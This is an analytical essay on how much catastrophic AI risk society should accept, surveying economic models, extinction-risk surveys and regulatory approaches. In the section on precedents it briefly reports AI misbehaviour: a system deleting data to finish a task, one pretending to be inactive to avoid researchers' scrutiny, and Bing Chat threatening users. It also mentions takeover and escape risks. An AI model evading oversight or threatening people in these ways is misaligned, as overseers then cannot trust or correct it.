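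Uncertainty about the limit does not always prevent a decision. Conte and Kelly cite an estimate that eliminating carbon emissions would cost 7.4% of world output. If preventing extreme warming is worth more than that, the choice is the same whether it is worth 10% or an infinite amount. Suppose a set of AI safety rules would remove a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. If the rules cost 0.1% of consumption, they are worth adopting at every value of *λ* in the table. A halt to AI development that removed the same risk but cost 20% of consumption would be worth it only at the highest value. Real rules would probably remove only part of the risk. If they removed a tenth of it, their value at a *λ* of 100 would fall to about 0.1% of consumption, so rules that cost 0.1% would only just break even.

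## How much catastrophic risk would AI's benefits justify?

Those break-even sums treat the cost of a safety rule as a known share of consumption. But if a rule slows AI down, people mainly lose the growth and medicine that AI would have brought, and a regulator needs some way to weigh that loss against a chance of extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts both into one calculation. The highest acceptable risk ranges from under 2% to over 90%, depending mainly on how much people value extra wealth and whether AI would also lengthen their lives.

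### Where the cutoff comes from

In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but carries a hazard rate *δ*, the chance per year that it causes extinction if it has not done so already. After *T* years of running the AI, consumption per person has grown from *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c* = *c*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gT*</sup>, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e<sup>−*δT*</sup>. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so extinction is a large but finite loss, and the infinities of Weitzman's dismal theorem don't arise. Society chooses *T* to maximize:

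e<sup>−*δT*</sup> × *u*(*c*)

Running the AI slightly longer adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) through growth, where *u*′(*c*) is marginal utility, and takes away *δ* × *u*(*c*) through the extra risk. People should stop when these are equal:

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year. If the hazard rate is 1%, the right side is 10, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. If the hazard rate is 2%, the right side is 5, which is already below 6, so they should never start.

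How soon they should stop depends on risk aversion, the *η* of Weitzman's model. With a hazard rate of 1% and *η* at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be 33%. With *η* at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

### One gamble at two levels of risk aversion

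Jones's second version is closer to a regulator's decision about whether to permit a technology. Society can reject the AI and keep growing at 2% a year, or adopt it and grow at 10% after a single, immediate chance of extinction. If the future is worth *U*<sub>0</sub> without the AI and *U*<sub>1</sub> with it, provided that humanity survives, the highest acceptable risk is:

1 − *U*<sub>0</sub>/*U*<sub>1</sub>

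Say the chance of extinction is 10%. Jones discounts future utility by 1% a year, and people also have a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes. The values below are in years of today's consumption.

- With *η* at 1, the future is worth 350 without the AI and 550 with it. A 90% chance of 550 is worth 495, so society should adopt the AI.
- With *η* at 2, the future is worth 325 without the AI and about 342 with it. A 90% chance of 342 is worth about 308, so society should reject it.

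The cutoffs are 36% and 4.9%. The answer flips because, with *η* at 2, there is a limit to how much utility people can get from consumption. On Jones's scale that limit is 7, and the average American is already at 6. Even infinite consumption starting tomorrow would raise the cutoff only to 7.1%.

No experiment will reveal the correct *η* for a gamble with human survival. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. At that value, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10%, so the two options in the example would be almost equally good.

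### What longer lives change

The answer flips again if AI also improves medicine. Jones supposes that it halves ordinary mortality to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With *η* still at 2, the future with AI is now worth 458, and a 90% chance of it is worth 412, well above 325. Extra years of life count for so much because they don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones's cutoffs are:

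| Risk aversion (*η*) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For anyone with an *η* of 2 or more, then, the economic case for a dangerous AI rests almost entirely on its medical benefits, and the longer lives may not depend on the dangerous system. Suppose safer, specialized AI could halve mortality on its own while the economy grew at its usual 2%. The future without the dangerous AI would then be worth 438 instead of 325, and the cutoff for adding it would fall from 29% to about 4%. A rule that restrains the most capable general models but leaves drug discovery alone therefore gives up much less than one would conclude from the table.

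Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer, and acknowledges that it may be best to delay until they cannot lower the risk any further.

### How much to spend on safety

Even if society goes ahead with AI, spending money to reduce the danger can be worthwhile. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million at which American agencies typically value a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

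In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. His baseline is a 1% risk, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He calculates that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, and it is at least 1% in 65% of them. In a third of the simulations, it is best to spend nothing, typically because the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

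The results depend heavily on how effective the spending is. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, Jones's baseline falls to 7.2%. If only a fifth of the total risk is removable, the baseline falls to 5.9%.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The formula in the March 2025 working paper includes the full benefit of ten years of spending but appears to include only one year's cost. Including all ten years' cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's 15.8% is the right answer for a 10% risk. For a 5% risk, the best share is about 8% of GDP. For a 1% risk, it is zero, unless spending a year's GDP could remove more than about 80%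 of the removable part of the risk.

Justifying a very large budget therefore requires a much higher estimate of the danger than Jones's baseline. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who trusts those figures can still defend spending several percent of GDP.

Small programmes are easier to justify, because the first measures may be far more effective per dollar than the model assumes. A $10 billion programme would cost each American about $30, so if a life is valued at $10 million, it would pay for itself by lowering the risk of extinction by 3 in a million. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies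 spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Officials should likewise ask how much an expensive safety evaluation would lower the risk before requiring it, because even an enormous danger doesn't justify an evaluation that has no effect on it.

### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner question whether slowing technology makes people safer. They distinguish the risk of living with dangerous technology from the risk of developing it. The first kind, *state risk*, builds up over time. If the world faces a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe for a century before it has good defences, the total risk is about 10%. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the total is about 5%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the annual risk would continue forever.

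Wealth strengthens this effect in their model because, as people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so they accept stricter safety policies. The hazard rate rises with technology and then falls, a pattern they call the "existential risk Kuznets curve". Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if *η* is greater than 1. In one simulation, that chance is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

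This argument for going faster applies to technology as a whole. If AI speeds up but defences against it keep improving at the same rate as before, the total risk can rise. The two economists give an example in which such an acceleration makes catastrophe certain when survival had been possible.

AI's risk may also be largely of the second kind, *transition risk*, which comes from each new step. If every new generation of models carries the same chance of disaster at any speed, then slowing down leaves the total transition risk unchanged and adds months of state risk, as Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. But if haste makes each step more dangerous, for instance because developers skip tests, slowing down can help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

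Their conclusion also relies on governments becoming more cautious as they get richer. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered. This objection is serious for AI, where fear of falling behind China is a standard argument against restraint. The two economists warn that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, because growth makes people safer in their model partly by bringing severe regulation sooner. They support targeted safety measures that do little damage to technological progress in general. Requiring tests of frontier models could qualify, but a tax on all computing would be harder to defend.

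### The cost of delay for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation but is also likely to die without it, only more slowly.

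Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy compared with never launching it if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below 97%. This cutoff depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount later years at 3% a year, the cutoff falls to about 44%. Without discounting, the cutoff would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives.

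It is more useful to ask how long to wait while safety improves. Suppose the risk is 20% today and a year's research would lower it to 18%. In Bostrom's model, people have a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch. Launching now gives them 1,120 expected years of life, and waiting a year gives them 1,121, so the delay makes almost no difference. If safety improved more slowly, they should launch now. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is less than ten years.

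But a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year is about three times too high for a short delay. The 62 million people who die each year are less than 0.8% of the world's population, because most people with 40 years left won't die soon. At that rate, waiting a year in the example gives people about 1,140 expected years of life, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. It would be worthwhile even if the research lowered the risk only from 20% to 19.4%. Bostrom's mortality model therefore makes him too impatient, although a delay that brought no safety progress would still result in millions of deaths.

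Jones's second model gives a similar estimate of how much risk reduction would justify a delay. With *η* at 2, mortality halved and a 10% risk, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 9.5%. If AI brings only growth and the risk is 4%, lowering it to just under 3.9% is enough. By either method, three months of testing that reliably removed one percentage point of extinction risk would be well worth the delay.

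Bostrom also considers the possibility that safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable enough to study directly. In many of his scenarios, the best strategy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This strategy would favour light rules on early development and a strict check before release. Periodic tests improve on a fixed pause because developers can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

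That strategy is safe only if the danger starts at deployment, as Bostrom assumes. If a model could escape control or be stolen while its developers were still studying it, hurrying to reach that stage would be dangerous. Developers would also have to honour the pause when competition was fiercest. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

### Future generations

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are already alive. In a discussion of the paper, he said he would not endorse this view all things considered, but thought it worth examining as one part of a more complicated ethics. Including future people could greatly change his conclusions about delay. A person who dies next year, before superintelligence arrives, loses the chance of a very long life. Someone who would be born in 2200 loses little if superintelligence arrives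 in 2060 instead of 2040, but will never live at all if it causes extinction.

The less Jones discounts future people's welfare, the more they count in his calculation. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because even a small chance of extinction threatens an endless future. But if AI also halves mortality, a very low discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90%. Every later generation would also live longer, and there would be more people, since Jones keeps the birth rate constant. In a simpler example where the number of births each year is fixed and AI doubles everyone's lifespan, the acceptable risk is 50%.

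Both results depend on the choice being now or never. If people can adopt the AI a few decades later, when it is safer, nearly all those future generations still get their long lives. A regulator who cares about them could therefore accept a high risk if the only alternative were rejecting AI forever, but only a very low risk for launching it this year.

Shulman and Thornley doubt that democratic governments can base their policy on the enormous number of possible future people, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. Jones counts far fewer future people in his paper on spending. Including one generation the size of today's population raises his baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, though the problem with his formula affects that figure too.

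### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it?

A single cutoff for society hides large differences between people. With *η* at 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption instead of 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a hazard rate of 2%, this person should want to run it for a while, but the average American should not. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. But poor or sick people have these reasons to accept the risk only if they would share in the gains. Extinction would kill everyone, but AI's profits could go mostly to a few companies, and patients in poor countries often wait years for new medicines.

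A regulator also cannot assume that developers will choose an acceptable risk because a catastrophe would kill them too. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. An elderly founder may have little to lose by hurrying, and a selfish one would give no weight to the deaths of eight billion other people.

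These models also leave out consent. Nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction the way a heart patient can refuse an operation. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. We can't infer from such answers what risk people would accept in return for a cure for cancer, but they make it hard to presume, on the basis of a formula, that the public has agreed to a 10% chance of extinction.

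Requiring everyone's consent would not work either, since some people will object to any policy, including a delay. Delay also puts patients at risk without their consent, because some will die waiting for a treatment. Governments already act without everyone's consent when they approve drugs or go to war, but they can compensate some of the people they harm, and voters can remove them. Neither is possible after an extinction, which is a reason to set the acceptable risk below the average person's cutoff and to let elected governments, not developers, decide how far below.

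## Are estimates of AI catastrophe good enough to act on?

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only if someone can estimate the risk. Estimates of the chance that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity, informally called P(doom), differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at effectively zero. A regulator using any of the cutoffs in Jones's table would reject the technology on Yampolskiy's figure and accept it on LeCun's.

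### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), they start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models owes an explanation to the people who lose by it, and an expert's guess of 10% is not an adequate explanation. They consider three ways to justify an estimate and argue that none works for AI.

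One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. For extinction by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. None of these shows how likely developers are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way to estimate a risk is to use a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and politics.

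The remaining option is to trust forecasters with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that accuracy on ordinary questions is little evidence of accuracy on rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet they calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better score under a common scoring rule.

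Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate the difficulty because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, in which case luck outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. That is still a lot of questions, and someone would also have to argue that skill at predicting other rare events carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does, which is a more convincing objection than their calculation.

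They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, since they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. But they assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, nobody can be confident of that either if the risk is so hard to estimate.

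### Do the parts of the scenario have precedents?

Tokson, who would multiply the chances of the steps leading to extinction, answers that each step has precedents, even though the whole has never happened:

- **Developers build an AI more capable than people.** AI systems already beat people at chess, Go and many standardized tests.
- **The AI does not share human goals.** One system trained to sort data found that the quickest way was to delete it all. Another pretended to be inactive to avoid its researchers' scrutiny.
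- **The AI displaces humanity.** Invasive species have wiped out native ones, and since humans came to dominate the Earth, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

The reply is strongest on capability, where researchers can measure progress and check forecasts against it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of capability milestones. The reply is weaker on misaligned goals, because a deleted file is far less serious than a permanent loss of control. The comparison with invasive species shows little more than that displacement is possible, because people build AI systems and can test them first, which the birds that rats wiped out could not do with rats.

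An estimate made by multiplying three probabilities is still uncertain. If each probability could be anywhere between 20% and 80%, the product could be anywhere between 0.8% and 51%.

Tokson's argument about the law is stronger. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification with only rough estimates of the danger, and many existing laws would be invalid if governments could not act on beliefs that reasonable people reject. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle makes more sense as a sliding scale, where a government needs a better justification to prohibit open models than to require developers to report accidents.

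### What surveys have found

Tokson also relies on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. That is true of only one version of the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. In October 2023, 2,778 of them replied, a response rate of 15%. Randomly chosen groups gave their probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with different wordings of the cause:

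| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. But 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

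The last row is a reason to be wary of using these figures. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Grace and colleagues found an even larger effect of this sort in forecasts of progress. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116.

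Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of around 50% to a similar question. Grace and colleagues checked whether their respondents were unusual and found no large bias, though they could not rule one out.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, compared forecasts by specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The two groups debated for four months in a 2022 tournament that rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group changed the other's estimates much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on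 AI risk* describes a follow-up in which 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics examined why they disagreed. The two groups' final estimates were about 20% and 0.12%, respectively.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has questioned a standing panel of experts since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, so these are more considered answers than most polls get. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios:

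| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A regulator can use the gap between the rows by watching which scenario is coming true. Experts and superforecasters also agree much more about smaller disasters. The median expert estimated a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster estimated 70%.

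Headlines about "catastrophe" can mix up these two types of event. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. But a collapse of democratic norms was enough to count as catastrophic, as was a loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so these figures shouldn't be compared with estimates of extinction.

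Individual warnings are even harder to weigh. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. This is his judgment rather than a measurement, and "high" could mean 10% or 60%.

### How good were the earlier forecasts?

Some of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%, but AI did reach that level by then. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists.

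AI researchers' forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave 2047 as the date for machines doing every task, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. Experts also disagree widely about particular milestones. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only a 30% chance.

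Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who insisted on using the tournament's figures to prefer the superforecasters' to the specialists'. The results on AI progress count against that advice but support the larger objection. Accuracy on the 38 questions did not correlate with views about long-run risk, so the forecasters' record cannot settle who is right about extinction.

Someone who underestimates AI's abilities doesn't necessarily underestimate its dangers. But the 2026 panel's estimates of catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100 are five times higher if progress is rapid, so someone who had expected slow progress has a reason to raise their estimate of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that, within nine months, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters more than experts.

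### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that arguments from extinction allow absurdly small probabilities to determine policy. In the thought experiment known as *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a vast number of people if you refuse. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the number is large enough, the expected loss from refusing is greater than the value of the wallet.

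Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, discusses some scientists' suggestion that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", a structure of quarks that could collapse the Earth into an extremely dense sphere. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $600 million, so anyone could block an experiment by inventing a way for it to end the world.

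One reply is to ignore any probability below a plausibility floor, but this leads to odd choices wherever officials set the floor. The approach resembles Gardiner's demand that a threat be realistic, and the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Most people, however, would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving many more, and so on. After enough of these trades, they are left with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. A floor forces them to refuse one of the trades, even though it hardly differs from the one before.

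*Bounded utility* limits how bad any outcome can be. If nothing counts as worse than a loss of $600 trillion, a threat with a 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of coming true is worth paying at most 60 cents to avert, however much harm the mugger threatens. As with the limits in Pindyck's climate model, the result depends on the chosen bound.

Phillips-Robins has more confidence in the approach of growing more sceptical as claims get bigger. If you give a 10% chance to the claim that one programme will save ten lives, and a one in 100 billion chance to the claim that another will save a billion, the first saves one life in expectation and the second a hundredth of a life.

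AI policy doesn't need any of these devices if the survey figures are even roughly right. A 5% probability is one in 20, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% would mean about 30 million expected deaths among people alive today. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% chance of billions of deaths would have drastic implications, so they dispute the figures themselves.

The objection is stronger against particular rules. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% but a proposed rule would lower it by only one part in a billion, the case for the rule again depends on a tiny probability.

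### What evidence should policy wait for?

Some politicians and researchers want to base regulation on observed harm instead of forecasts. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of frontier models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors proposed a less demanding standard, under which only "highly committal" policies would need strong evidence of the risk.

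Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also neglect harms that are hard to measure. Even a good record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on its tenth mission after nine successful ones.

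Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with similar statements about tobacco in 1965 and climate change in 1990. The resemblance is close enough to be a good reason to ask who gains from delay, and they point out that five of the seventeen people behind the 2024 proposal had company ties that their article did not list. But the resemblance doesn't show that the demand for evidence is wrong, since the same demand would have been right about saccharin.

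The best argument from advocates of early regulation is that some rules produce evidence. A duty to document tests or report accidents helps a government find out whether there is a danger, so it makes little sense to require proof of the danger first. Their opponents largely agree. In 2025, Bommasani, Narayanan and others recommended incentives for testing models before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a government needs for costly restrictions.

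In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the blogger and chartered engineer prof serious (2026) warns that restrictions based on speculation can perpetuate themselves, because they prevent the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty used to justify them. The alternative would be an "observatory" with access to company data and reports of accidents and near misses, and a direct route to authorities that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict its use.

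This position is less hands-off than the warning about speculative harms suggests. Some companies would share their data only if the law made them, and officials could treat tests and near misses as proof of serious risk and act before anyone was hurt. Acting quickly would work well against a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it would not help much once thieves had copied a dangerous model's weights, or if a system caused a disaster without warning.

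### How a US agency could justify a rule

An American agency that wanted to restrict frontier AI would have to do more than cite a survey. Phillips-Robins wrote in 2022 that a presidential order and Circular A-4, a White House guidance document, required agencies to evaluate a proposed rule either by comparing its costs with its benefits or by setting a target and finding the cheapest way to reach it. No agency had by then published a cost-benefit analysis that tried to estimate the value of regulating a misaligned general AI.

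Phillips-Robins opposes using the precautionary principle to fill this gap, reasoning much as Friedman does that any choice, even to do nothing, is an implicit bet on the size of the danger. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to quantify catastrophic risks as far as they can, show how uncertain the numbers are, and make a case for the rule in words that is plausible without the calculation. Phillips-Robins proposed adding this guidance to Circular A-4 and issuing a presidential order requiring relevant agencies to report every year on catastrophic risks in their field.

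Breakeven analysis shows how far an agency could get with the existing estimates. Suppose a rule would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and the agency values a life at $10 million, as in Jones's calculation. Leaving aside when the catastrophe would happen, and treating disempowerment as equivalent to death, the rule is worth this much to each American:

| Estimate of the risk | Who gave it | Value of removing a tenth |
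|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Sceptics in the follow-up to the tournament | $1,200 |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, 2022 | $3,800 |
| 3% | Median AI specialist, 2022 | $30,000 |
| 10% | Median AI researcher, 2023, asked about losing control | $100,000 |

A rule that cost each American $30 would be worth adopting on any of these estimates, because even on the lowest it would only have to remove a four-hundredth of the danger. For a rule that cost $20,000 per person, the agency would have to decide whether to believe the specialists or the superforecasters, and it would have no track record to base that choice on. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against a halt to AI development than against mandatory testing.

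The agency would still need to estimate how much of the danger its rule would remove, and none of these surveys provides that estimate. It could explain how the rule would work. For example, a test would show whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and if it can, the developer would have to fix it before release. Officials and outside experts can check each step of that explanation, even if they cannot agree on the probability of extinction.

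## Should a regulator act now or wait for evidence?

Officials who disagree about how dangerous a technology is may still expect to know more in a year or two. While they wait for that evidence, they can let companies release the technology and step in if it proves harmful, or they can delay its release until someone finds out whether it is safe. Economists have a good argument for delaying release, but it holds only if the release would be hard to undo and people would learn something by waiting.

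### What an open choice is worth

The argument comes from conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices like whether to build on a wilderness before anyone knows how much people will come to value the untouched land. Nobody can restore the wilderness after building on it, but a planner who leaves it alone can still build later. Leaving it alone therefore has an *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Even a planner who cares only about average outcomes, not risk, should count this value.

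The same reasoning applies to an AI system that a regulator could approve for two periods. There is an 80% chance that the system is harmless and yields a benefit of 10 in each period of use. Otherwise it yields nothing, and releasing it causes an irreversible loss of 100. The regulator's options are worth:

- Release at once: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4
- Reject for good: 0
- Hold back for one period, learn the answer, and release only if harmless: 0.8 × 10 = 8

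A regulator who ignored the chance of learning would compare −4 with 0 and reject the system. Accounting for option value avoids a ban in this case, but it delays release if the chance of harm is 12% instead of 20%. Immediate release is then worth 5.6, so the same regulator would approve the system, but holding it back for a period is worth 8.8.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that an action's irreversibility is a drawback to weigh against its benefits and does not rule the action out. In this example, immediate release is still the best choice if the chance of harm is below about 9%.

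An OECD chapter explains that the argument for delay depends on an opportunity to learn, as well as on uncertainty and irreversibility. If nobody learned anything during the delay, the regulator would face the same gamble with one fewer period of benefits. Release would then be worth −12, and the regulator should reject the system. If research took place but missed a real danger 30% of the time, holding back would be worth 2. If it missed the danger more than 40% of the time, rejection would be better. A government that orders a pause in AI development therefore needs a plan for what researchers will learn during it.

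### When only use reveals the answer

In 1980, David Collingridge of the University of Aston described a problem with timing regulation, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of chatbots in secondary schools. Once schools have adopted them, it may be impossible to go back, even if they turn out to harm learning.

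Collingridge recommended trial and error with technologies that people can still change, so that mistakes do little damage. In the two-period example, suppose that only use can reveal whether the system is harmful. The regulator could allow a trial at one-tenth scale, with one-tenth of the benefits and damage. The trial is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. Full use in the next period, if the system proves harmless, is worth 8 as before. The total is 6.8, almost as good as learning whether the system is harmful without using it.

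This result assumes that a small trial reveals as much as full use. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the case for a trial depends on how much use is needed to get the information. If a one-tenth trial had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the harm, a clean result would lower the chance of harm from 20% to 18.4%. The regulator would still have to reject the system, so the trial would have been a waste. This trial would need at least a 62% chance of exposing the harm to be worth running. A month with a few thousand users might show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it would probably not show how growing up with one affects children.

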